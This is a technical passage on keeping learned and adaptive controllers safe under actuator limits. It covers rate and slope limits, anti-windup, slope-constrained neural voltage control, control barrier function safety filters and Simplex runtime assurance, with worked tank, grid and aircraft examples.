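Suppose a controller commands this elevator to swing 5 degrees either way once a second. The peak rate is 31 degrees per second, and the elevator follows. A swing of 20 degrees either way would require 126 degrees per second, which is more than the elevator can reach, so it moves at full speed throughout. It traces a triangle wave that reaches only 15 degrees and lags the command by 41 degrees of phase, not counting the actuator's ordinary lag. That would use up nearly all of a 45-degree phase margin. As with the MIT rule, the loop can pass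 every test with small commands and become unstable with large ones. Gaudio and colleagues list pilot-induced oscillation among the consequences of rate limits. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive late and add to the motion they are meant to stop.

Rate limits also shrink the range of deviations from which an unstable plant can recover. Suppose an upset occurs in the example plant while u is zero. If the command is limited to 1 in magnitude and its rate of change to R per second, a controller can recover only from deviations below R(1 − e^(−1/R)). For R = 1 this limit is 0.63, compared with 1 when the command can change instantly.

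### Slope limits

A clamped correction can hold the plant permanently off its set point, but limiting the correction's slope can prevent this. Let x be the deviation from the set point and d(x) the correction. If d(0) = 0 and the slope of d never exceeds L in size, then |d(x)| ≤ L|x|, so the plant dx/dt = −2x + d(x) converges to zero whenever L < 2. If d(0) is slightly off zero, x still settles within |d(0)|/(2 − L) of zero for L < 2.

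For the tank with delay, the calculation uses the loop's largest amplification of a sinusoidal correction, which is a factor of 3.0 at a baseline gain of 0.4 and occurs at the ten-minute period mentioned above. The small-gain theorem states that a loop stays stable if the product of the amplifications around it is below 1. A correction with a slope of at most 0.33 therefore cannot destabilise the tank, even if the slope keeps changing or the network's computation adds more delay. If the network only strengthened the baseline by a constant amount, the loop would remain stable up to a slope of 0.45. The 0.33 limit is lower because it has to hold for every network with that slope.

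An upper limit on a network's slope does not guarantee stability when the network has to stabilise the plant. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, a network with zero slope everywhere satisfies any such limit but lets the state diverge. To stabilise this plant, the network's command must also oppose x with a slope that stays above 1.

### Windup and false learning

When a limit is active, the plant receives a different command from the one the controller computed. A controller that doesn't account for the difference can adapt incorrectly to the plant's response.

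The simplest case is windup, which affects controllers that add up past errors. Give the tank, without its delay, the controller

u = −0.4x + I, with dI/dt = −0.05x

and a heater that can add at most 1 degree per minute above its normal level. A cold leak of 1.5 degrees per minute then lasts for twenty minutes. The heater is soon fully on, but the tank still falls to 4.5 degrees below its set point, and the integral I climbs to 3.3. After the leak stops, the tank needs less than four minutes to return to 60 °C. The heater stays fully on for ten, because the integral has to unwind first, and the temperature overshoots by 5 degrees.

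Anti-windup methods stop this. The simplest one freezes the integral while the heater is at its limit. In this example it reduces the overshoot to less than half a degree.

Adaptive controllers can also learn something false, and the error remains after the limit is no longer active. Take the computer-controlled tank, where the deviation obeys

y(next) = 0.9y + βu, with β = 1

and the controller sets its gain to 0.4 divided by its estimate of β. Suppose it knows the 0.9, the heater command can change by at most 1, and the tank is 10 degrees too warm. The controller requests −4 and the heater delivers −1, so the temperature drops to 8 degrees above the set point instead of 5. An estimator that uses the requested command concludes that β is 0.25, and the gain rises to 1.6. The next request is −12.8, the heater again delivers −1, and the estimate falls to 0.08. After two minutes the gain is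 5.1. Near the set point, where the heater is no longer at its limit, that gain multiplies each deviation by −4.2 per minute.

Averaging over more data would slow the estimator's drift but not change its direction, and each rise in gain would still make the next request larger. Giving the estimator the command that the heater actually delivered fixes the problem here, because both measurements then fit β = 1 exactly.

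### Adaptive laws that account for the limits

That fix does not apply directly to controllers that adapt using the error between the plant and a reference model, because only part of that error comes from wrong parameters. The rest comes from the part of the command that the actuator did not deliver, and the controller should not learn from it.

Gaudio and colleagues separate the tracking error caused by the limits from the rest of the tracking error. Their limiter takes the clamped command, subtracts the command now going to the plant, divides by a short time constant (0.05 seconds for the F-16) and clamps the result to get a permitted rate of change. The controller can therefore compute at every moment how far the delivered command falls short of the requested one. It uses a model to compute how much tracking error this shortfall should have caused, subtracts that amount from the measured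 error, and adapts on the remainder. In the tank example, the controller predicted 5 degrees and measured 8. The missing 3 units of command account for all 3 degrees of difference, so the controller would not adapt. A second adaptive law estimates how strongly a shortfall affects the plant, and this estimate starts to change only once a limit has been reached.

In one simulation, the F-16 loses 75 per cent of its pitching moment coefficient, and the commanded pitch rate changes every two seconds. The fixed baseline controller does not settle before the next change. An adaptive controller without limits tracks well but commands elevator rates above 200 degrees per second. With the real limits imposed, the loop becomes unstable under the usual adaptive law. The modified law keeps it stable, with about half the accumulated error of the baseline.

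The second aircraft is a hypersonic vehicle at Mach 6 that is unstable without control. It loses half its control effectiveness, and its centre of gravity moves slightly to the rear. The baseline lets the angle of attack grow too large, and the usual adaptive law again goes unstable, while the modified one tracks the commands. These results are strong evidence against simply adding a clamp to an existing adaptive controller. They are weaker evidence of how much damage the modified law can handle in general, because they come from a few chosen faults in simulation.

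The proof assumes a linear plant that the designer knows except for the effectiveness of each input and an unknown term that acts through those same inputs. It requires known bounds on both, and each input must keep some effectiveness in the expected direction. The plant must also have no hidden motion that grows while the output stays at zero. Even then, the guarantee is local. It holds if the aircraft starts close enough to its intended motion, the initial parameter errors are small enough, and the pilot's commands are modest relative to the limits. According to the paper, an earlier anti-windup scheme came without a stability proof for adaptive systems and may destabilise some of them.

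Ghosh and Bhasin (2025), in *State Constrained Model Reference Adaptive Control with Input Amplitude and Rate Limits*, take another route. Instead of clipping a command that is too large, they generate one that never reaches the limits. For a single input, the command obeys

d²u/dt² + du/dt + αu = Kv, with α = (U₂² − (du/dt)²)/(U₁² − u²)

Here v is the command an ordinary adaptive controller would send, K is a gain that the method adjusts, and U₁ and U₂ are the limits on size and rate. The term αu acts like a spring that stiffens near the size limit. With U₁ = 1, U₂ = 2 and u momentarily constant, α is 4 near u = 0, 21 at u = 0.9 and 201 at u = 0.99. The proof shows that barrier Lyapunov functions, which become infinite at a limit, stay finite, so the limits are never reached. Another such function keeps the plant's state within a chosen bound.

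This gives a stronger result than Gaudio and colleagues' method, because it limits the state as well as the command, and it needs no optimisation at each step. But Ghosh and Bhasin assume that the plant is stable on its own, although its dynamics may be unknown. They also assume that the designer knows exactly how the inputs act, has bounds on the disturbance and on the ideal gains, and could match the reference model if the plant were known. Their feasibility conditions also set a minimum for the state bound. The method therefore suits a plant like the tank, but doesn't cover the hypersonic vehicle or the plant dx/dt = x + u.

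### Slope limits in grid voltage control

Researchers have developed slope limits furthest for local electricity grids. Voltages should stay within 5 per cent of their rated value, but rooftop solar panels push them up at midday and electric car chargers pull them down in the evening. The inverters that connect panels and batteries to the grid can counteract both effects by injecting or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work but shifts the voltage.

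The standard model is linear:

v = Rp + Xq + 1

The vector v lists the voltages at the grid's connection points, called buses, as fractions of the rated value. The vectors p and q list the active and reactive power injected at each bus. The matrices R and X come from the resistance and reactance of the lines, and the model leaves out line losses. For ordinary lines X is positive definite, so raising reactive power at a bus raises the voltage there, and no nonzero combination of reactive power injections leaves every voltage unchanged.

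Each inverter measures the voltage deviation v at its own bus and lowers its reactive power by u(v) at every step. The deviations then obey v(next) = v − Xu(v). With a single bus and u = kv, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − Xk, so the loop is stable if Xk lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound ensures that the inverter pushes the voltage in the right direction, and the upper bound keeps any overshoot smaller than the original error.

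*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) extends this to many buses whose inverters do not communicate. Each network must give zero output at zero deviation, and its slope must stay between 0 and a limit kᵢ for its bus. The loop is then stable near the rated voltage if 2X⁻¹ − diag(k) is positive definite, where diag(k) is the diagonal matrix of these limits.

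In their two-bus example, X has diagonal entries of 0.20 and 0.97 and off-diagonal entries of −0.16. If both buses have the same limit, it can be at most 2.0. Choosing the pair of limits with the largest product instead gives about 7.3 for the first bus and 1.5 for the second. The first inverter can react much more strongly because it has little effect on the voltage, but the second inverter's maximum slope falls by a quarter.

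In *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) include the time ΔT between updates. The permitted slopes are proportional to 1/ΔT, so the upper limit rises as updates become faster. In continuous time, only the sign condition remains, which requires the inverter's response to be monotone, always pushing harder against a larger deviation. A designer can then guarantee stability in the model without knowing X.

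### Building a network that meets the condition

Training alone does not ensure that a network meets these conditions, so both groups build them into its structure. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. For positive deviations, each unit switches on at its own threshold, and the network takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The slope of each linear segment is then the sum of the weights of the units that are on. A second set of units handles negative deviations in the same way.

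Suppose three units switch on at deviations of 0, 2 and 5 per cent, with weights 3, −2 and 4. The slopes on the three stretches are the running sums of the weights: 3, 1 and 5. All three are positive, so the response is monotone even though one weight is negative. The network would be acceptable at the first bus of the example, because every slope is below 7.3, but not at the second. Training can use any weights and thresholds that keep every running sum between zero and the limit. The response can then be far more flexible than a straight line, and it meets the condition throughout training. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the same construction to grid frequency, where increasing networks set the power injected at each bus.

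### What the simulations found

Cui and colleagues tested their method on a standard 33-bus feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers. A neural network trained without the slope limits produced large voltage oscillations. They scored controllers on voltage deviations and control effort combined, with lower scores being better. The average score was 0.44 for the best linear rule, 0.38 for neural networks with the same slope limit at every bus, and 0.36 for those with a separate limit at each bus.

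Feng and colleagues ran larger tests, with 500 scenarios on each of four feeders. Voltages started 5 to 15 per cent away from their rated value. They compared the monotone network with a tuned linear rule and with an unconstrained network trained by the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average number of steps until the voltages recovered.

| Feeder | Linear rule | Monotone network | Unconstrained network | Scenarios where the unconstrained network failed |
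|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

The monotone network brought the controlled buses back into range in every scenario. On the smallest feeder, it did slightly better than model predictive control, which plans ahead with the linear grid model and took 4.6 steps. The network needed 0.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 450 for model predictive control.

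When the unconstrained network worked, it was often much faster. On the three-phase 13-bus feeder, it averaged 5.4 steps in the scenarios where it worked, while the monotone network averaged 14.6 across all scenarios. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the constraint slows the controller, since the unconstrained network may have worked only in the easier scenarios. But the constraint does slow it somewhat, which Feng and colleagues describe as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness.

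Part of that loss comes from requiring every inverter to be monotone on its own. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, relax this requirement for grids where some inverters can exchange measurements. For any two sets of voltages, they multiply each inverter's change in output by its change in voltage, and require only that the sum of these products is not positive. One inverter's output may then move in the same direction as its voltage if other inverters compensate. They give each group of communicating inverters a neural network whose output is a convex function of the group's voltages. The inverters' outputs follow the negative gradient of this function, which guarantees that the condition holds. They applied the method to a 49-bus model of the campus grid at the University of California,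 San Diego, with 13 controllable solar generators.

### When the grid model is wrong or late

The upper slope limit is reliable only if the designer knows X accurately. X can change when a utility opens or closes switches, because this changes the path from a bus to the substation. Suppose a bus has X = 0.5 and its inverter has a slope of 3. Each step multiplies a voltage deviation by −0.5, and the voltage settles. If switching then connects the bus through a longer line and raises X to 0.8, the factor becomes −1.4, and the oscillation grows by 40 per cent per step. Cui and colleagues assume that X is known and suggest estimating it from smart-meter data, perhaps once a day. A reconfiguration between two estimates would leave the old limits in place.

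Frequent updates provide a margin against such errors. For one 13-bus network, Feng and colleagues report that their condition holds at any update rate above 0.82 per second. Their simulations used one update per second, so a 22 per cent increase in X would have eliminated the margin. Real inverters can update thousands of times a second, so the paper focuses only on the monotonicity condition.

A monotone network with no upper slope limit is safe only if the loop has no delay. If the inverter acts on a voltage that is one step old, the limit on Xk for a single bus drops from 2 to 1, and at two steps it drops to 0.62. Faster updates don't help when the delay is a fixed time, such as a tenth of a second for filtering and communication, because the same delay then spans more steps. With very fast updates, the loop follows the shower equation, and the product of X, the slope (now per second)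 and the delay must stay below π/2. With X = 1 and a delay of a tenth of a second, the slope can't exceed about 16 per second.

Yuan and colleagues treat noise, latency and modelling errors as extra terms in their equations, and prove that bounded errors cause only bounded deviations. This result is useful for sensor noise but less reassuring for latency, because the error from an outdated measurement grows with the oscillation it causes, so nobody can bound it in advance. Their inverters move a fraction ε of the way to the network's target at each step. For a single bus, the theorem requires ε to be below 2/(1 + L²X²), where L is the network's largest slope. With LX = 2 the limit is 0.4. A direct calculation shows that at ε = 0.39 the loop remains stable with one step of delay but not with two.

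The linear model is another source of error. Yuan and colleagues point out that stability from every starting voltage in the linear model implies only local stability on the real, nonlinear grid, and they leave the size of the safe region for future work. In *NEO-Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2025) replace the linear model with ReLU networks trained to predict voltages from power injections, and report better regulation than linear and heuristic baselines on a 33-bus system. A more accurate model should allow better slope limits, but proving stability would then require bounding the slopes of both the learned grid model and the controller.

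A limit on output can invalidate a guarantee based on slope. The theorem of Feng and colleagues assumes that the response keeps growing with the deviation, which no real inverter can do. Yuan and colleagues clip each output to the inverter's capacity in practice but leave the clipping out of their stability analysis of the convex design. The omission matters when inverters share measurements. For example, two inverters that respond with −(v₁ + 0.9v₂) and −(0.9v₁ + v₂) together satisfy the collective condition. If the first voltage falls by 2 per cent and the second rises by 1 per cent, the second inverter injects more reactive power even though its own voltage is rising, and the first inverter's response compensates for this. If the first inverter is already at its limit, its output doesn't change and the collective condition fails. The proof then no longer applies, although the grid may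 still be stable because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

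## Checking each command against the state of the plant

A fixed output limit does not change with the state of the plant. Suppose commands to the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u are limited to between −1 and 1. A command of +1 is harmless when x is −0.8, but at x = 0.9 it takes the plant past x = 1 within about 0.05 seconds, after which no command within the limit can bring it back. The limit allows the command in both cases. Engineers can do better by checking each command against the measured state just before sending it to the actuator.

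*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to check commands against the state of the plant. A safety filter changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe. A fallback scheme passes commands unchanged until a monitor finds the plant too close to an unsafe state, then switches to a trusted controller. Both treat the learned controller as a black box, so engineers needn't repeat the safety analysis each time they retrain it.

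### The barrier condition in a tank

Take a tank whose level must not exceed 5 metres. Its area is 10 m², liquid leaves at 0.1 m³ per second, and a learned controller chooses the inflow q. The filter uses the same kind of safety function h as Mirtaba and Cohen's adaptive law, here the distance to the limit:

h = 5 − level

Keeping h at or above zero is the goal, but a filter that acted only at h = 0 would act at the last possible moment. The barrier condition limits the approach instead:

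dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the plant may use up its remaining margin. If the condition always holds, h never falls faster than e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero. The function h is called a control barrier function if there is always an available command that satisfies the condition.

Suppose the level is 4.6 metres and α is 0.02 per second. Then h = 0.4, and the level may rise by at most 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 metres per second. It rises at (q − 0.1)/10, so

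q ≤ 0.1 + 10 × 0.008 = 0.18 m³ per second

The filter passes a command of 0.15 from the learned controller unchanged, but reduces a command of 0.25 to 0.18. If the controller always commanded more than the filter allows, the level would come within 15 centimetres of the limit after 50 seconds and keep getting closer, but would never exceed it.

In general, at each step the filter finds the command u that minimises |u − u_L|² subject to the barrier condition, where u_L is the learned controller's command. For a plant of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is linear in u, so this is a small quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. With a single condition and no actuator limits, the solution has an explicit formula.

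A larger α lets the learned controller work closer to the limit but leaves less time for corrections. It also requires the filter to update more often. If the filter updates every Δ seconds and holds the inflow constant in between, one step can multiply h by as little as 1 − αΔ, so α must stay below 1/Δ to keep h positive. The time between updates could be up to 50 seconds with α = 0.02, but only half a second with α = 2.

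### When no safe command exists

The calculation assumed that the inflow could change instantly. Suppose the valve can change it by at most 0.002 m³ per second each second. At a level of 3 metres, the barrier condition permits an inflow of 0.5 m³ per second. Reducing the inflow to 0.1 m³ per second takes 200 seconds, and the water rises 4 metres in that time, so the tank overflows whatever the filter does. At the start, the filter's commands already required the valve to close four times as fast as it could.

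Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states in which the plant currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, the states from which it can also avoid breaking one later. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but is not safe. In the tank, the level rises by 25(q − 0.1)² metres while the valve closes at full speed, so the safe set is the states where h is at least that large.

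| Level | Inflow permitted by the barrier condition | Highest inflow from which the slow valve can still prevent overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4.0 m | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4.6 m | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 4.9 m | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The barrier condition is too lax when the tank's level is low and stricter than necessary when the tank is nearly full. The tank is simple enough for an exact formula, but a plant with eight or more state variables usually isn't.

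Backup barrier functions do not need a formula. The designer supplies a backup controller that stays within the actuator limits, and a small backup set in which this controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the tank, the backup controller closes the valve at full speed, and the backup set contains every state with a level up to 5 metres and an inflow no higher than the outflow. While the plant runs, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state over a fixed horizon. If the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in the backup set, the current state is safe. The filter then applies barrier conditions to points along this path. With suitable functions in place of the constant α, the backup controller's command is always safe, so a safe command always exists.

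The horizon limits how much of the safe set the filter can find. Closing the valve from an inflow of 0.38 takes 140 seconds, so a filter that simulated only 60 seconds would reject that state even though it is safe.

### The closed-form solution

This method requires a lot of computation. At every step, the filter has to calculate how each point on the simulated path would shift if the present state changed, which for n state variables means integrating n + n² equations. It then has to solve a quadratic program with many constraints. Aircraft computers may be too slow for this, and certification rules may prohibit solving such a program in flight.

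van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, restrict the choice to mixtures of the learned controller's command and the backup command u_B:

u = (1 − μ)u_L + μu_B, with μ between 0 and 1

Each condition along the path then takes the form a + bμ ≥ 0. The smallest permissible μ is the largest value of −a/b among the conditions with positive b, or zero if none of these values is positive. Computing it requires no solver. The mixture respects the actuator limits because it lies between two commands that do, and μ = 1 is always available.

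The slow valve illustrates this if we apply the condition only to the highest level on the simulated path. Suppose the level is 4.6 metres, the inflow is 0.2, and the learned controller commands the valve to open at full speed. If the backup controller took over now, the level would peak at 4.85 metres, leaving a margin of 0.15 metres. Opening the valve at full speed would reduce this margin by 0.02 metres per second, while closing it at full speed would preserve it. With α = 0.02, the filter allows the margin to shrink by 0.003 metres per second, so μ is 0.85 and the valve closes at 70 per cent of its full speed.

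The method needs 3n equations instead of n + n², which is 24 instead of 72 for the fixed-wing aircraft that van Wijk and colleagues simulated. The aircraft flew at 200 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace, with a steady banked turn as the backup manoeuvre. The new filter, the full quadratic program and an older method that chose μ from a hand-tuned curve all kept the aircraft inside, but the older method made it roll back and forth along the boundary. The same oscillation appeared in a simpler simulation of a moving point.

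These were single demonstrations, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The method's main drawback is that the filter blends every input with its backup value in the same proportion. If the aircraft only needs more bank, the filter also moves its other command towards the backup value.

### Plants that are still being learned

A barrier condition needs a model of the plant, but an adaptive controller is used because part of that model is unknown. One remedy is for the filter to assume the worst case. Suppose the tank's outflow could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.1 m³ per second. A filter that always assumes 0.05 permits an inflow of only 0.13 m³ per second at a level of 4.6 metres. If the true outflow is 0.1, the learned controller can never hold the level above 4.75 metres, however long it has been running.

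*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) makes this caution temporary. The adaptive controller follows a reference model, and the filter adjusts the command that drives the model. The filter keeps the model back from the boundary by a buffer at least as large as the plant's current lead over the model. If the real level is 0.15 metres above the model's, for example, the model has to stay at or below 4.85 metres. As the tracking error dies away, the buffer shrinks to a small value chosen by the designer. Fisher and colleagues prove that this happens without persistent excitation, because the buffer depends on the tracking error, not on the accuracy of the parameter estimates.

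The proof requires a known range for the parameters and a safe set with no passage narrower than the worst possible tracking error. That error shrinks as the adaptation gain rises, so a narrow safe set needs fast adaptation. A second version drops the condition on width and also covers plants where the strength of the inputs is unknown. It uses the adapted model far from the safe set's boundary, assumes the worst-case parameters close to the boundary, and interpolates in between.

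Fisher and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated 1.1-kilogram mass on a spring, whose desired path led into a pillar. The initial estimate of the spring's stiffness was less than half the true value. Both versions kept the mass out of the pillar. Two earlier adaptive barrier methods did too, but they kept the mass at a distance from the pillar that depended on the initial uncertainty in the parameters. The second version's command chattered when the controller updated 100 times a second. The chatter disappeared with faster updates, or when the controller used incoming data to narrow the parameter ranges.

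Neither version accounts for actuator limits, and neither does Mirtaba and Cohen's adaptive safety method. A designer with an uncertain plant and a weak actuator therefore can't rely on either proof.

### Imperfect state estimates

Filters also need the plant's state, which sensors measure with noise and often only in part. An initial estimation error usually grows along the simulated path. Suppose the level estimate in the tank with the slow valve may be wrong by 0.05 metres and the inflow estimate by 0.01 m³ per second. After 50 seconds of simulation, the predicted level may be wrong by 0.1 metres. For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, a three-second horizon multiplies any initial error by 20. With a longer horizon, the filter for this plant can identify more of the safe set but needs a larger margin.

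van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, build this margin into the backup method. They surround the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path, and require the whole tube to stay within the constraints and end in the backup set. Their proof shows that a safe command within the actuator limits then always exists. As more measurements arrive and the estimate improves, the tube narrows and the filter intervenes less.

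In one simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate below 0.1 radians per second, while its main controller was designed to push it past that limit. The initial state estimate could be wrong by up to 0.02. An ordinary backup filter, which treated the estimate as the true state, let the spacecraft exceed the limit, while the filter with the tube did not.

The guarantee depends on a bound on the estimation error, which the spacecraft example assumes instead of deriving. It also assumes a perfect plant model. Van Wijk and colleagues have treated model error in other work, but there they assumed the state was known exactly.

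### Switching to a fallback controller

A filter has to work out a corrected command at every step. A fallback scheme only has to decide which of two controllers to use. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running plant. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a verified controller to fall back on, and a decision module that chooses between them. (Papers on Simplex often call the fallback a baseline controller.)

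The decision rule uses the fallback's recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback is certain to keep the plant safe. If the advanced controller's command would take the plant outside this region within one time step, the module switches to the fallback. For a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as possible, the region contains every state in which the braking distance v²/2a is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

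Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply the rule. The module can shrink the region by the furthest the plant could move in one step, and switch as soon as the plant leaves the smaller region. It can simulate the proposed command for one step. Or, if the model is uncertain, it can compute every state the plant might reach in that step and switch if any of them is unrecoverable.

The step has to cover every delay between one check and the moment the fallback's command takes effect. This includes the time between samples, the computation, and the switch itself. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u again, with commands limited to 1 and the point of no return at x = 1. If the total delay is T and the learned controller may send the worst command throughout, the module has to switch before x passes

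2e^(−T) − 1

This boundary is 0.81 when T = 0.1 seconds, 0.48 when T = 0.3 seconds, and zero when T = 0.69 seconds. At that last value, the learned controller could never safely be in control, even when the plant is at rest.

An overly cautious boundary also does harm, because unnecessary switches interrupt the plant and make operators distrust the system. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions from barrier functions and tests them on a detailed model of a microgrid, a small local power network. The fallback took control only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The design also kept the microgrid safe when an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs.

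### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback controller keeps control once it has taken over. This is simple and safe, but a single bad command can end a mission. For the learned controller to return, the switching rule needs hysteresis, meaning the condition for returning must be stricter than the condition for staying.

Phan and colleagues propose two such conditions. Under the first, control returns to the learned controller only if simulating it for a number of steps triggers no switch. Under the second, control returns once the plant is a set distance inside the switching boundary. In the example with a boundary of 0.81, a fallback that keeps control until x falls to 0.4 takes 1.15 seconds at full command. If the learned controller then immediately sent the worst command again, the plant would be back at the boundary 0.26 seconds later, so control could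 switch about once every 0.7 seconds on average. A dwell time that applies only to the return can make these switches less frequent.

Returning control to the learned controller makes more sense if it has improved in the meantime. In the Neural Simplex design, the network keeps proposing commands while the fallback runs the plant. A simulation predicts the effect of each proposed command, and the network trains on the results, with a penalty for every unrecoverable proposal. The plant's safety doesn't depend on whether this training succeeds, because the decision module still checks every command.

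A safety mechanism can spoil training. In a related experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms and a million time steps per run. In half of the runs, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command with its own, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other half, an unrecoverable command ended the attempt, and the network learned from that command and a penalty. They tested every trained network from the same 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every test, and those trained with penalties never did. A network trained behind a filter may therefore always need the filter, unless it also learns from the commands the filter blocked.

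### Using a fallback that nobody has verified

Simplex depends on a fallback with a known recoverable region, which is hard to establish for a nonlinear plant. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking complete recovery plans while the plant runs. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds a sequence of commands that should bring the plant to a state where it stays safe. The decision module simulates the combined sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and sends its first command. If it is unsafe or late, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

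The safety proof is that the module starts with a safe sequence and only replaces it with another safe one, so it always has a safe sequence to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. A second theorem is that if both controllers and the module work ideally, the advanced controller's command reaches the plant at every step.

| | Original Simplex | Neural Simplex | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
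| Verified in advance | Fallback and decision module | Fallback and decision module | Decision module and one initial safe sequence |
| After an unsafe command | Fallback stays in charge | Fallback takes over until the retrained network can return | Stored sequence runs until a new one passes the check |
| Checking at each step | One step ahead | One step ahead, and sometimes further before a return | A complete recovery |

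Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots and aircraft that had to cross a circle without colliding. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

The aircraft were detailed F-16 models. Their fallback was a set of neural networks designed to avoid collisions between two aircraft and adapted to larger groups. The module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet.

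| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. The smaller separation under Black-Box Simplex shows that it interfered less.

It is less certain whether the checks would finish in time. For the robots, a check that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. At that speed, one processor could simulate 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, so a real system would need faster code or many processors.

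A stored sequence also contains no feedback, so a small disturbance on an unstable plant would grow while the sequence ran. Stored sequences suit a robot that can coast or a drone that can land.

### The aviation standard and NASA's proofs

ASTM F3269-21, a standard practice published in 2021, applies the Simplex idea to aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods, such as a learned controller. The standard surrounds the complex function with trusted parts: an input manager that handles incoming data, a safety monitor, and a switch that passes control to one or more recovery functions. The trusted parts are simple enough to verify thoroughly, so the safety argument doesn't have to rely on the complex function.

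Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove the safety of such a design at NASA with PVS, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their general rule reduces the problem to three claims. First, the aircraft starts safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can already take over. Second, while the untrusted controller is in charge and checks are at most τ seconds apart, the aircraft stays safe, and the fallback can still take over whenever the monitor's condition fails. Third, from any state where it can take over, the fallback keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs. If control can return to the untrusted controller, the rule adds a fourth claim, that the monitor's condition holds again whenever the fallback gives up control.

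In one example, a drone meets another head-on and its fallback moves it sideways. Let D be the required separation, V the top speed of each drone and A the sideways acceleration. The drone needs √(2D/A) seconds to move far enough aside, so the fallback has to take over while the gap is still larger than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 50 metres, V = 15 metres per second, A = 4 metres per second squared and τ = 0.5 seconds, this comes to 215 metres. Every extra tenth of a second between checks adds 3 metres. In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The warning zone around the inner region must be as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the turning radius.

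The remaining example, a drone following another, shows why engineers still have to read what a computer has proved. As printed in the paper, the condition requires a smaller gap when checks are less frequent, which can't be right. If the follower is 10 metres per second faster, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and may go one second between checks, the drones can close 35 metres before their speeds match, but the printed formula allows for only 24. The mistake may be only in the printed text. Either way, engineers have to confirm that the proof's premises describe the aircraft, because a proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from them. Slagel and colleagues report proofs but do not report any flights.

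### What the guarantees assume

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real plant differs from it significantly. In the example of the tank with the fast valve, debris might halve the outflow to 0.05 m³ per second while the filter still assumes the original rate. A learned controller that always commands too much inflow would then raise the level from 4.6 metres to above 5 metres within 48 seconds. If the walls are high enough, the level would settle at 5.25 metres. The barrier condition therefore limits the damage from a small model error but doesn't prevent the violation. To prevent it, the designer has to assume the lowest plausible outflow.

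A faulty sensor can do more harm, because the filter and the learned controller often share it. If the level reading sticks at 4 metres, the filter keeps allowing an inflow of 0.3, and the tank overflows after 50 seconds. Giving the monitor its own sensor protects against this.

The fallback also has to work as well in an emergency as the analysis assumed. If wear halves the speed of the slow valve, a tank at 4.6 metres with an inflow of 0.2 peaks at 5.1 metres instead of the 4.85 the monitor predicted. Fallbacks rarely run in normal operation, so such a fault can go unnoticed until the fallback is needed. Regular tests of the valve, like those operators run on a plant's safety trips, would reveal it.

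### Choosing between a filter and a fallback

A filter suits a learned controller that usually works well but sometimes issues commands that would violate a constraint, on a plant where engineers can write down that constraint and model how each command affects it. The filter's corrections are small, so the plant keeps working as intended. But a filter enforces only the constraint it was given. If the network fails completely and always commands the maximum inflow, the filter holds the tank level just below 5 metres indefinitely, which is safe but useless.

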